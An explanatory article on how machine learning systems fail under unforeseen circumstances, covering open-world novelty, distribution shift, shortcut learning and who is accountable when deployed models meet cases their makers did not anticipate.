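# Unforeseen circumstances and AI systems in the open world: safety, robustness and accountability

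## From closed tasks to the open world

In artificial intelligence (AI), an unforeseen circumstance is a situation that the people responsible for a system did not consider before they put it to use. AI systems encounter such situations because developers build them from a finite set of examples and assumptions, which cannot cover everything the systems will meet in use. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) gives examples such as chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 when the disease was new, and a Onewheel, a motorised board with a single tyre, appearing in front of a self-driving car. These situations raise technical questions about how systems fail and how engineers can detect or limit the failure, as well as ethical and legal questions about who is responsible for the harm.

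Researchers call a setting a *closed world* when they assume that everything relevant to the task has been listed in advance. Chess is an example, with its fixed board, pieces and rules. In an *open world*, a system can encounter objects, events or rules that its designers did not list and its training data did not contain. Public roads, hospitals and streams are open worlds.

### Training, testing and the fixed distribution

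Developers build most current AI systems by machine learning. They collect training examples, each of which pairs an input $x$ (say, a photograph) with the correct output $y$ (the name of the thing in it). A computer then searches for a function $h$, the *model*, whose output $h(x)$ comes close to $y$. A *loss function* $L$ puts a number on each mistake; in the simplest version a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. Training looks for a model with a small average loss over the $N$ examples:

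$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

A small value here proves little, since a flexible enough model can memorise its examples and still do badly on the next photograph. Developers therefore keep back some examples, the *test set*, and measure the loss on those. What they want to estimate is the *expected error*, the average loss over every case that could come up, with each case weighted by how likely it is:

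$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,L(h(x),y)\,]$$

The letter $P$ stands for a probability distribution, which describes how often each input occurs with each correct answer. The usual assumption is that the training examples, the test examples and all future cases are independent draws from the same $P$. If that is true, the error measured in testing is a good estimate of the error on future cases. For example, if a classifier has a true error of 10% and its developers test it on 1,000 images, the measured error will fall between about 8% and 12% in roughly 95 tests out of 100. A bigger test set narrows the range.

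Now suppose that the cases in actual use come from another distribution, $Q$. The user then cares about $R_Q(h)$, which the test did not measure. A kind of input with probability zero under $P$ adds nothing to $R_P(h)$, whatever the model does with it, so two models with identical test scores can behave quite differently when that input arrives. A million more test images from $P$ would make it possible to estimate $R_P(h)$ to within a tiny fraction of a percent, but the error on the new kind of input would remain as unknown as before. The model may still perform well on $Q$, but someone has to check that separately.

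Learning theory has the same limit. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, points out that its guarantees hold only when the training and test distributions are equal. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts machine learning with control theory, the mathematics behind the automatic controls of aircraft and cars. Engineers can use control theory to show that a physical system has an extremely low chance of failure, but they have no comparable method for modern machine learning.

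### A classifier of stream insects

Dietterich's example comes from ecology. The United States Environmental Protection Agency surveys the health of streams each year by sampling their mayflies, stoneflies and caddisflies, because the mix of species shows which pollutants have been in the water. Field workers stir up the stream bed and catch the larvae in a kicknet held downstream. An expert then has to identify each specimen at least to genus, which is slow and tedious.

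Dietterich's group at Oregon State University set out to automate the identification. Entomologists collected about 100 specimens from each of 54 kinds, which covered most of the relevant insects of the Pacific Northwest, and the group trained a classifier on photographs of them. Dietterich put its accuracy at about 90%, which was a success by the standards of the closed task.

A net in a real stream also collects things outside the 54 kinds. There are some 76,000 species of freshwater insects worldwide, about 1,200 of them in the United States, and a sample also contains leaves, twigs and rubbish. The group had trained its classifier to draw boundaries between the 54 kinds, and those boundaries divide the space of all possible images into 54 regions, so every image is assigned to one of the kinds. The classifier will therefore mislabel a photograph of a leaf as a stonefly, a mayfly or another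 of the 54 kinds.

The damage is easy to work out. Let $\alpha$ be the share of field images that show something outside the 54 kinds, and assume that the classifier does as well on the other images as it did in the laboratory. Then

$$R_{\text{field}} = (1-\alpha)\times 0.10 + \alpha \times 1$$

If one image in five shows a stranger, the error rate is 28%, nearly three times the laboratory figure. If half do, it is 55%. The test score stays at 90% in both cases, because $\alpha$ describes the stream and the test set contains no strangers.

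An obvious remedy is to let the classifier abstain when its confidence is low. But Dietterich reports that a leaf only sometimes lands near a boundary between two kinds, where confidence drops. Any confidence threshold will reject some insects of known kinds and accept some objects of unknown kinds. A stricter threshold increases the first error rate and reduces the second. The *equal error rate* is their shared value at the threshold where they match. In 2011, Dietterich put it at 20% for distinguishing new kinds from the 54 known ones, and he considered the classifier unusable until somebody dealt with the problem.

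The group's published test with animals from outside the training set used a smaller version of the system. In *Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples* (2010), Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a classifier on nine kinds of stonefly, and it identified 94.5% of test images correctly. They also tested 26 graduate students and faculty members on photographs of the two kinds that the classifier confused most often. After training on 50 labelled images, these people could tell the two apart 78.6% of the time, while the classifier identified more than 90% of each correctly, even though it had to choose among all nine kinds. The researchers then mixed in ten common stream animals that were not in the training set. The equal error rate, at which the system rejects stoneflies as often as it accepts other animals, was between 20.1% and 23.2%, depending on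 how they split the data. A stricter threshold removed 89.8% of the other animals but also 38.9% of the stoneflies. The system was better than people at telling similar stoneflies apart, but it did rather poorly at detecting animals it had not been trained on.

The effect of a 20% equal error rate again depends on the stream. If a sample contains 1,000 insects of known kinds and 100 items of other kinds, the system keeps 800 of the insects and lets in 20 of the other items, so about 2% of what it counts is foreign matter. If there are 1,000 other items instead of 100, it lets in 200, and a fifth of the count is wrong even if the classifier names all the known insects correctly.

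Recognition has improved a lot since then. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, report about 95% accuracy on known species for a benchmark of Central American insects. In random pairs of one unknown-species image and one known-species image, their method gave the unknown image the higher "strangeness" score 96% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of unknown. The corresponding figure for the 2010 stonefly system was 86% to 88%, though on different animals and photographs. The hardest unknowns were local species, which can look very similar to a species on the list. On images from a separate source, Barro Colorado Island in Panama, a threshold that held one of the two kinds of mistake to 5% left the other at 16%. Part of the improvement came from training on extra images of species outside the list, which the researchers could supply only because they expected unknown species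 to appear.

Many tools in use have no such provision. SpeciesNet, a system for identifying animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, was trained on more than 60 million images of about 2,000 species. But *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) classes it as a closed-world model, since it cannot identify a species missing from its training data. Vision-language models train on images and text from across the internet, yet *TerraIncognita* (2025) describes a closed-set bias even in these models, because they work from a limited set of candidate answers.

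### Robustness, safety, hazard and accountability

A wrong count of stoneflies does little harm by itself, but the same mechanism in a car or a hospital can injure someone. Discussing those cases requires a few terms from engineering and law.

A *hazard* is a state of a system and its surroundings that is likely to lead to harm, such as a car passing a cyclist at speed with half a metre to spare. *Safety* means keeping the risk of harm acceptably low. A train that halts because a signal has failed is safe, although it has stopped doing its job. CSET defines *robustness* as continuing to operate within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. Dietterich's *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* also requires a robust system to remain successful despite errors in its models, failed sensors, changes in the world, operator mistakes and cyberattacks,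 so the halted train would not qualify.

*Accountability* is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain what happened, answer for it and put it right. Unlike robustness, which a model can have or lack, accountability applies only to the people and organisations that build, sell or use the model.

Safety engineers have also traditionally worked in a closed world. They define the task and the conditions of use, list the known hazards, set a safety margin for each and then optimise the design within those margins. Dietterich calls the result "robust yet fragile". The design withstands the listed hazards but has no safety margin for any others. Optimising for cost or weight makes this worse because it tends to push a design close to the limits of what works, where a small change in conditions can cause a failure that nobody had seen before.

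### The open world as a research problem

Computer scientists have long worried about how AI systems handle unforeseen circumstances, and two presidential addresses to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, discussed the problem in general terms. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, Horvitz (2008) called for research beyond closed-world methods and described incompleteness in sensing, reasoning and representation as "inescapable" for relatively simple reasoners in a complicated world.

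In his 2016 address, Dietterich divided the history of AI by what researchers took to be uncertain. From 1958 to about 1984 they studied problems such as chess and theorem proving, where all the facts are available and the difficulty is in the computation. From about 1980 they also took on problems such as medical diagnosis, where the doctor does not know the disease but can list the candidates and give each a probability. Dietterich called these uncertainties "known unknowns". He argued that the field had reached the "unknown unknowns", the aspects of the world that a system's models leave out.

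Dietterich concluded that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world, for two reasons. First, nobody can list every condition an action depends on. A car will start if it has fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but there must also be no potato in the tailpipe, and the list of such conditions is endless. AI researchers call this the *qualification problem*. It is just as impossible to list all the consequences of an action, which is the *ramification problem*. Second, the error of a learned model grows with the model's complexity and shrinks with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data to be accurate.

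By 2025 the topic had a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) defines the field by sudden, unannounced changes that degrade a system's performance because it operates in conditions "unanticipated by the designers or not covered by training data". It also calls for systems that notice the change and adjust quickly, without waiting for their developers to retrain them. Much of the work in the issue grew out of SAIL-ON, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. Its organisers separated the teams that built the systems from the teams that invented the surprises. In earlier experiments the same people had often done both, so they knew in advance what their systems would face.

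The "or" in that definition joins two separate matters, what the training data cover and what the designers anticipated. Something can be missing from the data and still be easy to anticipate. In the stream insect project, a leaf was new to the classifier, which had no region for it, but familiar to anyone who had emptied a kicknet. By Dietterich's account, his group saw the problem once it considered running the system on real samples. An insect species that no scientist has yet described would be new to everybody, though an entomologist could have told the group that such species exist and that one might end up in the net.

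These differences affect what should have been done beforehand and who should be held accountable afterwards. More training images or a conversation with a field biologist might have solved the problem with the leaf, but neither would have supplied a picture of the undescribed species. When a deployed system fails in a case that nobody prepared for, it therefore matters whether the case was new to the model, to its makers, or to everyone.

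## What makes a circumstance unforeseen

Researchers have proposed several conflicting definitions of novelty, most of which concern only the system. Dietterich's is a good starting point because it also includes the designer.

### The task, the model, the designer and the world

Dietterich describes four regions, each inside the next. The smallest is the *task*, the range of situations the system must handle to do its job. The *modeled universe* is everything the system can represent with its features and categories. The *known universe* is everything the designer knows about. The *possible universe* is everything that could happen, which is presumably unlimited.

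A surprise can fall into any of the gaps between these regions. A leaf in the kicknet fell between the modeled universe and the known one, because Dietterich's group knew about leaves but the classifier could not represent them. A flat tyre falls into the same gap if the car's steering software has no variable for the state of the tyres. A disease that no doctor has described falls between the known universe and the possible one. The gap between the task and the modeled universe hardly exists in a narrow system, because training teaches a classifier only the features it needs to separate its classes.

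Developers train foundation models on very broad collections of text and images. Dietterich describes these models' modeled universe as nearly identical to the known universe, but warns that what they have learned may be unreliable. A Onewheel would still be new to such a model, which should nevertheless have the features to represent it and tell it apart from other objects.

The diagram does not fit a model trained on much of the internet, which can represent languages, medicines and customs that its designers have never heard of. The diagram puts everything the system can represent inside what the designer knows, but for such a model the two regions overlap and neither contains the other.

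### Novelty as distance from experience

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, wanted a definition that would work for image classifiers, game-playing programs and robots alike. They separate the state of the world at time $t$, written $w_t$, from what the agent observes, $x_t$. The two are linked by a *perceptual operator* $\mathcal{P}$, which stands for the sensors and any processing of their signals:

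$$x_t = \mathcal{P}(w_t)$$

The observation usually contains less than the world does. The agent combines it with its own internal state $s_t$ to choose an action.

Next comes a record of experience, $E_t = \{w_1, \dots, w_t\}$, which lists every world state the agent has been through. The record sits outside the agent, so it includes states that the agent has forgotten or never stored. A *dissimilarity function* $D_w$ then measures how far apart two states are for the purposes of the task. Two photographs of one species in different light might have a dissimilarity of zero. A state $\check{w}$ is a *world novelty* if even the closest state in the record is further away than some threshold $\delta_w$:

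$$\min_{w \in E_t} D_w(w, \check{w}) > \delta_w$$

An *observation novelty* passes the same kind of test, but the function compares sensor data. An *agent novelty* occurs when the agent itself registers the input as new, either because it cannot match the input to any of its internal states or because it has a special state for such inputs.

In the stream insect example, the three kinds of novelty do not always occur together. If a leaf arrives and the system flags it, all three are present, and Boult and colleagues call the novelty *unanimous*. If the system labels the leaf a stonefly, the novelty is *ignored*. An undescribed species that looks exactly like a known one in photographs is an *imperceptible* novelty. A better classifier would not help, but a different sensor might. A smear on the lens that makes an ordinary stonefly look strange produces a *faux* novelty, since nothing in the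 stream has changed.

None of this tells us whether the change matters. For that, Boult and colleagues use *regret*, the loss from the action the agent took minus the loss from the best action available:

$$\mathcal{R}(w_t, a_t) = \ell(w_t, a_t) - \ell(w_t, a_t^*)$$

Regret can be assigned only after the event, because nobody knows the risk of an unknown thing in advance. A world novelty with very little regret is *managed*. A novelty is a *nuisance* if the regret calculated from the full state of the world differs significantly from that calculated from the observations.

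Boult and colleagues tried the definitions on CartPole, a standard simulated task in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The world state includes gravity, the length of the pole and the strength of the push, but the program receives only the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. They used a nearly optimal program that predicted one step ahead from fixed assumptions about the physics, then changed the physics without updating those assumptions. As the strength of the push moved away from the assumed value, the program's predictions got worse, but to the researchers' surprise the pole stayed up across a reasonable range of values. The same happened when they changed gravity or pole length. A change can therefore be large as measured by dissimilarity but harmless as measured by regret. A constant sideways force on the cart,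 however, reduced performance as it grew, and once it exceeded the strength of the push, no sequence of actions could keep the pole up.

Users of the framework choose the dissimilarity function and the thresholds, and according to the paper, any task has infinitely many theories of novelty. The framework also has no term for the designers, so an event they fully expect still counts as a world novelty if the agent has never encountered it.

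### Novelty as a change in the environment

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, defines novelty in terms of the environment instead of the agent's experience. A novelty is a transformation of one of four parts of an environment: its setting in space and time, the structures in it (objects, categories and the contents of agents' minds), the processes that change those structures, or the constraints on what can happen.

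Langley's example is an unmanned underwater vehicle designed for shallow coastal water that enters a different region. Unfamiliar kelp that can foul its propellers is a change in structures. Near a volcanic vent, upward currents and chemical reactions that degrade its batteries are new processes. A change in constraints might be a new rule in a race, and a change in setting might be water whose viscosity varies from place to place. Langley's learning problem covers only changes that are sudden, unannounced, fairly lasting and bad for performance. The altered gravity in CartPole would therefore fall outside it, though Boult and colleagues still class it as a managed novelty.

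Langley's approach suits experiments because a researcher can write down a change and run it in a simulator without knowing what any particular program has learned, and can give several programs the same test. But the same change may be new to one program and not to another. *NovelGym* (2024), a software environment for such experiments, gives the example of a flipped floor plan. This is a novelty for an agent that assumes a fixed layout, but may not be for one that navigates by lidar, which measures distances by laser.

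Boult and colleagues object more fundamentally that any theory which generates novelties must be incomplete, because the worlds it can describe and any list of transformations between them form a closed world by definition. This is right if the theory is supposed to cover everything that could happen. Langley claims less, offering "broad outlines" and no formalism. An experiment also needs less, since the change only has to be unknown to the agents taking part. When Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, made a straight beat a flush in poker, they knew the new rule but withheld it from the ten strategies that had to play under it.

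### Eight types of novelty in chess

Teams in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme used yet another definition. As Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *NovPhy*, report it, a novelty is a situation that violates an implicit or explicit assumption in an agent's model of the external world. A working group in the programme sorted such violations into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with changes to chess:

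| Type | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without a will of their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Things with a will of their own | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes more time over each move |
| Relations | Static relationships between several things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
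| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | Capturing a piece also removes the capturing player's piece |
| Environment | Elements that do not depend on any specific thing | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Series of changes not each caused directly by an agent | Captured pieces return after a delay |

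The new opening strategy and the slower opponent break no rule of chess. The rules define every legal move, which makes chess a closed world in that respect, but they do not determine what plan an opponent will follow or how long each move will take.

According to *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023), which restates all eight types in formal logic, the programme intended the levels to be mutually exclusive. The first row of the table shows why this is hard. A wider board counts as a change in an object in the hierarchy, but in Langley's terms it would be a change in spatial extent, and so a change of setting. Both classifications are reasonable, and the choice depends on whether the person describing the change thinks of the board as an object or a place.

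### Unknown unknowns

Dietterich used "unknown unknowns" for the aspects of the world that a system's models leave out. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses the term for errors that a model makes with high confidence, and calls errors made with low confidence *known unknowns*. Confidence here means the score between 0 and 1 that many models attach to each answer.

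They demonstrated this with 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They used half for training, but removed pictures so that all the remaining dogs were black and none of the cats were. Colour alone separates the two groups perfectly, so a model can learn to rely on it and ignore noses and whiskers. It will then confidently label a white dog a cat. To find such errors, the researchers took the images that the model had labelled "cat" with a confidence above 0.65 and grouped them by appearance and confidence. A search program then repeatedly picked a group and obtained the true label of one image from it, for up to a fifth of the images. It returned more often to groups where it had found mistakes, so it soon checked fewer white cats and more white chihuahuas and brown dogs. The method relies on the assumption that errors caused by a gap in the training data cluster together.

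White dogs are unknown unknowns because the model gives no warning when it misclassifies them, even though they are familiar to people. Dietterich's nested sets also leave out this kind of failure. The task was to tell cats from dogs, and the features needed to recognise a white dog were available, so the failure happened inside the smallest region. It happened because the model had learned the wrong rule from its examples.

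Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use "unknown unknown" in a further sense in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*. Their agent learns by trial and reward, and estimates the value of each situation, or *state*. An unknown unknown is a state the agent has no record of. When the agent reaches one, it adds the state to its records and starts with the average value of the states already there. The agent need not have made a mistake, and a confident error about a recorded state would not count as an unknown unknown. The state is unknown only to the agent, since the proofs assume a fixed, finite set of states that includes it from the start.

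A rare circumstance is not necessarily novel. In *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021) point out that a chief executive's salary is an outlier among a company's salaries but is not novel to someone who already knows about it. An event can also be surprising because it is very unlikely in its context, even if the agent has seen the same thing elsewhere.

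### Unfamiliar, unforeseen and unforeseeable

Most of these definitions describe what a system has met or can represent. Bringing in the people behind the system takes three separate words.

A circumstance is *unfamiliar* if it is unlike what the model was trained on, which one can in principle check against the training data. It is *unforeseen* if the people responsible for the system did not consider it beforehand. Evidence of what they considered includes design documents, hazard lists and the team's memories. A circumstance is *unforeseeable* if those people could not have considered it with reasonable effort and the knowledge available at the time. Calling a circumstance unforeseeable is a judgement, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much effort was reasonable.

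Five invented cases show how the words combine.

**The question in Welsh.** A British chain of garden shops puts a chat assistant on its website, built on a general language model trained on plenty of Welsh. A customer asks in Welsh whether two weedkillers can be mixed. The model answers fluently but wrongly, and the shop's filter for dangerous advice works only in English. Although the model's training covered Welsh, the assistant's makers did not foresee this case. They could easily have foreseen it. They knew that Welsh exists, so it belonged to their known universe, but they had never connected it with their product.

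A company lists wet leaves as a hazard for its delivery robot and plans a test for the autumn. It launches the robot in August, and in October the robot slides off a ramp covered in wet leaves. The training data included no wet leaves, so the case was unfamiliar to the robot, but the company had foreseen it and never tested for it.

The makers of a program that finds fractures in X-rays know that its training data included almost no patients with a certain rare bone disease. Collecting enough images would take years. They write the problem down, advise hospitals to have a radiologist read those patients' scans, and release the program anyway. It later misses a fracture in such a patient. The makers foresaw this and accepted the risk, so any argument is about whether they were entitled to accept it and whether their advice was enough.

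A fruit-picking robot stops for people, which it has learned to recognise from pictures of workers standing and walking. It does not stop for a man lying under a tree to mend a hose. That posture was absent from the training pictures and the developers had not thought of it, but anyone who works in an orchard could have told them about it.

A chest X-ray classifier goes on sale in early 2019. A year later, it labels patients as having ordinary pneumonia when they have a disease that no doctor had described when the classifier went on sale. The disease was absent from the model's training data, unforeseen by its makers and, it seems, unforeseeable by anyone.

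Four of the five cases were unfamiliar to the model, but the last was the only one for which the makers could plausibly claim that they had no chance to prepare. An input's distance from the training data therefore explains why a model failed, but is not enough to excuse its makers.

### How much detail counts as foreseeing

One objection is that whether an event counts as unforeseen seems to depend more on how it is described than on the event itself. Nobody in early 2019 could have named the new disease, but any doctor could have predicted that new lung diseases would appear. The same applies to every case. Everybody foresees an accident described only as "something will go wrong", but nobody could foresee one described down to the time, the street and the colour of the victim's coat.

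Even under a formal definition, what counts as novel depends on the designer's choices. In the framework of Boult and colleagues, nothing is novel if the threshold $\delta_w$ is larger than every dissimilarity. If the threshold is zero, every difference that the dissimilarity function registers is a novelty. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned the class "animal" from dogs and chickens. A tiger is new to it but still fits the existing class. Whether the classifier has met a new class depends on how finely its makers divided the classes.

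It is reasonable to judge a description of a circumstance by what it would have allowed people to do. "Something will go wrong" is too vague to support any particular precaution. The colour of a person's coat is too detailed, because no precaution depends on it. A useful description falls between these and is one that someone could have acted on. For a self-driving car, "a person moving at the speed of a bicycle on an object we have not listed" is enough to justify slowing down, and knowing the object's brand would not change that decision.

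On this view, the same event can be foreseeable for one precaution and unforeseeable for another. In early 2019 the makers of the X-ray classifier could have expected patients to arrive with diseases outside its list. That was enough to justify an option to abstain and some monitoring after the sale, but they could not train a detector for the new disease because no images of it existed. We could fairly criticise them for leaving out the option to abstain and the monitoring, but not the detector. Similarly, the teams that built agents for SAIL-ON knew the eight headings but not the actual changes, which the evaluators kept secret. A team could prepare its agent to notice that the rules had changed, but could not give it a strategy for captured pieces that return.

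So the word still has meaning despite the objection, but nobody can answer "was this foreseeable?" without first deciding how much detail is required. Courts have to make the same choice in negligence cases. The reply is also open to some dispute, because a sufficiently broad description supports precautions that are too burdensome for anyone to take, such as preventing every accident by never releasing the system.

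### Observer, time and level of description

*Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) generalises the framework of Boult and colleagues and informally describes novelty as "something that is unknown to another thing at a moment in time". In its simplest formal version, an observer has a set $X_t$ of known events at time $t$, and an event is novel if it is not in that set. This definition makes the observer and the time explicit. It also depends on the level of description, which is set by choosing which states to distinguish and which differences to ignore as irrelevant to the task.

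All the definitions above need these three things, though some leave one of them unstated:

| Definition | Observer | Time | What sets the level of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietterich: outside a region of the diagram | The system or its designer | Not stated; most naturally the time of design | The system's features, or the designer's concepts |
| Boult and colleagues: far from experience | The agent, judged from outside | Each moment $t$ | The dissimilarity function and its threshold |
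| Langley: a changed environment | Whoever describes the environment | Before and after the change | The terms used for settings, structures, processes and constraints |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues: a confident error | The model, checked by someone who knows the answer | When the model answers | The labels and the confidence threshold |
| Unforeseen | The people responsible | Before they put the system to use | The detail that a given precaution requires |

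Time is the easiest of the three to overlook. Car makers could not have included the Onewheel in a list of road users before it was invented, but they can now. Boult and colleagues also note that a change in the perceptual operator can make a scene novel to an agent that has seen it before, as when a transmission fault distorts the picture.

The people responsible for a model keep learning after its release, even if nobody updates the model. By the summer of 2020, the unchanged classifier in the X-ray example still had not been trained on the disease, but its makers could easily have learned about it from the news. If the classifier was still mislabelling patients then, its makers could no longer call the circumstance unforeseeable.

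## How systems fail when conditions change

The X-ray classifier in the last example gave the same answer for a given X-ray in 2020 as in 2019, but its results got worse because different patients were coming in. *Distribution shift* is any such difference between the training distribution $P$ and the distribution in use $Q$. Its effect on errors depends on which part of the distribution changed.

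### Inputs, labels and the rule between them

There are two ways to split a distribution over inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$, which researchers call *labels*:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

For a doctor, $P(y\mid x)$ might be the chance that a patient with a cough and a fever has flu, while $P(x\mid y)$ is the chance that a patient with flu has a cough and a fever. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) sorts the common shifts by which of these factors changes and which stays the same.

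In *covariate shift*, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ does not. For example, a post office's address reader gets many more envelopes written by children in December, but each address still refers to the same house. Suppose the reader gets 2% of adults' envelopes wrong and 20% of children's. If the children's share rises from 1% to 15%, the overall error rate rises from about 2.2% to 4.7%. The error rate would not change if the reader were equally accurate on both kinds of handwriting.

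In *label shift*, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x\mid y)$ does not. During an outbreak, more people have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as before.

In *concept shift*, $P(y\mid x)$ itself changes, so the same input has a different right answer. A British office reads 03/09 on an invoice as 3 September, while an American office reads it as 9 March. A program that learned to read dates in the British office will misread this date in the American office, even if the invoices look identical.

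The categories overlap somewhat. When flu becomes more common, a given cough is more likely to mean flu, so label shift usually changes $P(y\mid x)$ too. Zhao describes the names as diagnostic language and warns that the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking whether the part assumed to be stable is stable.

### The same test at two levels of prevalence

Label shift can ruin a medical test that still works exactly as designed. Take a test with a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that it raises an alarm for 90% of people who have the disease, and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning that it raises no alarm for 90% of people who do not. A hospital first uses it on patients referred by specialists, of whom 10% have the disease. It then offers the test to the general public, where the figure is 1%. For every 10,000 people tested:

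| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| People without the disease | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 900 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 8.3% |

Overall accuracy is 90% in both columns, so anyone who monitored only accuracy would miss the change. About eleven in twelve alarms are now false, but doctors used to the earlier alarms would still expect half of them to be correct.

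The calculation is simpler in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of disease by the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, here $0.9/0.1 = 9$. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11. If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can correct the stated risk without retraining. But the correction relies on $P(x\mid y)$ staying fixed. Sick people in a screened population may have an earlier and milder form of the disease than those referred by a specialist. The test would then miss more of them, and its sensitivity would fall below 90%.

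### A bound on the error in a new setting

Unlabelled data from a new setting are often cheap. A hospital may have thousands of old scans on file, even if nobody has recorded the right diagnosis for each. It would be useful to know how much these scans can reveal about a model's likely error there. Ben-David and colleagues gave a standard answer in 2010, for classifiers that choose between two labels. In the form that Zhao gives, the *source* $S$ is the setting that supplied the training data, the *target* $T$ is the new setting, and

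$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda^*$$

The error of the classifier $h$ in the target is at most its error in the source plus two further terms. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how different the two sets of inputs look to the family $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers under consideration:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \bigl|\,P_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - P_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\,\bigr|$$

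To compute it, one would take every pair of classifiers in the family, compare how often the pair disagrees in the source and in the target, and double the largest gap. This requires no labels. The last term is the combined error of the best joint classifier, the one member of the family that does best in both settings together:

$$\lambda^* = \min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}} \bigl[\epsilon_S(h') + \epsilon_T(h')\bigr]$$

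The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^*$. If $h$ is wrong about a target case, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $\epsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\epsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement in the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most half the divergence. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

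The invoices show why the last term matters. Suppose a program sorts them into the first and second halves of the year and, for simplicity, that every date consists of two numbers from 1 to 12, with all combinations equally common. The program makes no errors in Britain, and British and American invoices look exactly alike, so the divergence is zero. But half of the combinations pair a number up to 6 with a number above 6, and for these the correct half of the year differs between the two countries. Any classifier gets each of those dates wrong in one country or the other, so $\lambda^*$ is 0.5. The bound therefore allows an error rate of 50% in America, which is the program's actual error rate there.

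No one could have learned any of this from unlabelled American invoices, because $\lambda^*$ includes errors on the target data, and counting errors requires the right answers. Someone has to obtain labels from the new setting or have good reason to believe that the old rule still applies.

Some methods are meant to reduce the divergence by training a model so that a second classifier cannot tell from the model's internal features which setting an input came from. Zhao points out that this can increase $\lambda^*$ when the features that distinguish the settings also matter for the answer. For example, removing every sign of an invoice's country would remove the only clue to how its date should be read.

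In a newer approach, *testable learning with distribution shift*, the learning program receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and must either return a classifier with low error or reject the target data. This is better than assuming that every shift is harmless. But no test of unlabelled inputs could reject the American invoices in the example while accepting new British ones, because the two sets of inputs are identical.

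### Shortcuts

The bound also does not explain why training so often produces a model that works in one setting and fails in the next. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes many such failures to *shortcuts*, decision rules that do well on test data from the training distribution but fail on data from a different one. One example is the model that labelled white dogs as cats because its training pictures contained only black dogs.

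Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers removed the link between position and shape, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned to go by position. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. An ordinary test set could not show which rule the network had learned. The choice depended partly on the network's design, and the researchers note that a convolutional network, which processes all parts of a picture in the same way, could not have relied on position.

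A more serious case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well pneumonia-detection models worked across hospital systems. Geirhos and colleagues report that performance was surprisingly low on scans from new hospitals. The model had learned to recognise the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could combine this with how common pneumonia was there to predict pneumonia.

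Suppose 30% of patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 1% at another, and both send the same number of scans. A model that recognises only the hospital, and gives every scan from the first a high score and every scan from the second a low one, will rank a random pneumonia patient above a random patient without pneumonia about 78% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital the figure is 50%, no better than chance. The shortcut works only because prevalence differs between the two hospitals, and it is useless at a third hospital with different tokens.

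More data of the same kind will not solve this. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts, because the associations behind them often occur naturally, as when cows stand on grass. Data in which the association varies would help. If tokens are linked to pneumonia in the same way at every training hospital, the data contain no evidence that the link is unreliable. A radiographer could have told the developers that the tokens were there, though perhaps not that a model would use them.

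### Equal test scores, different models

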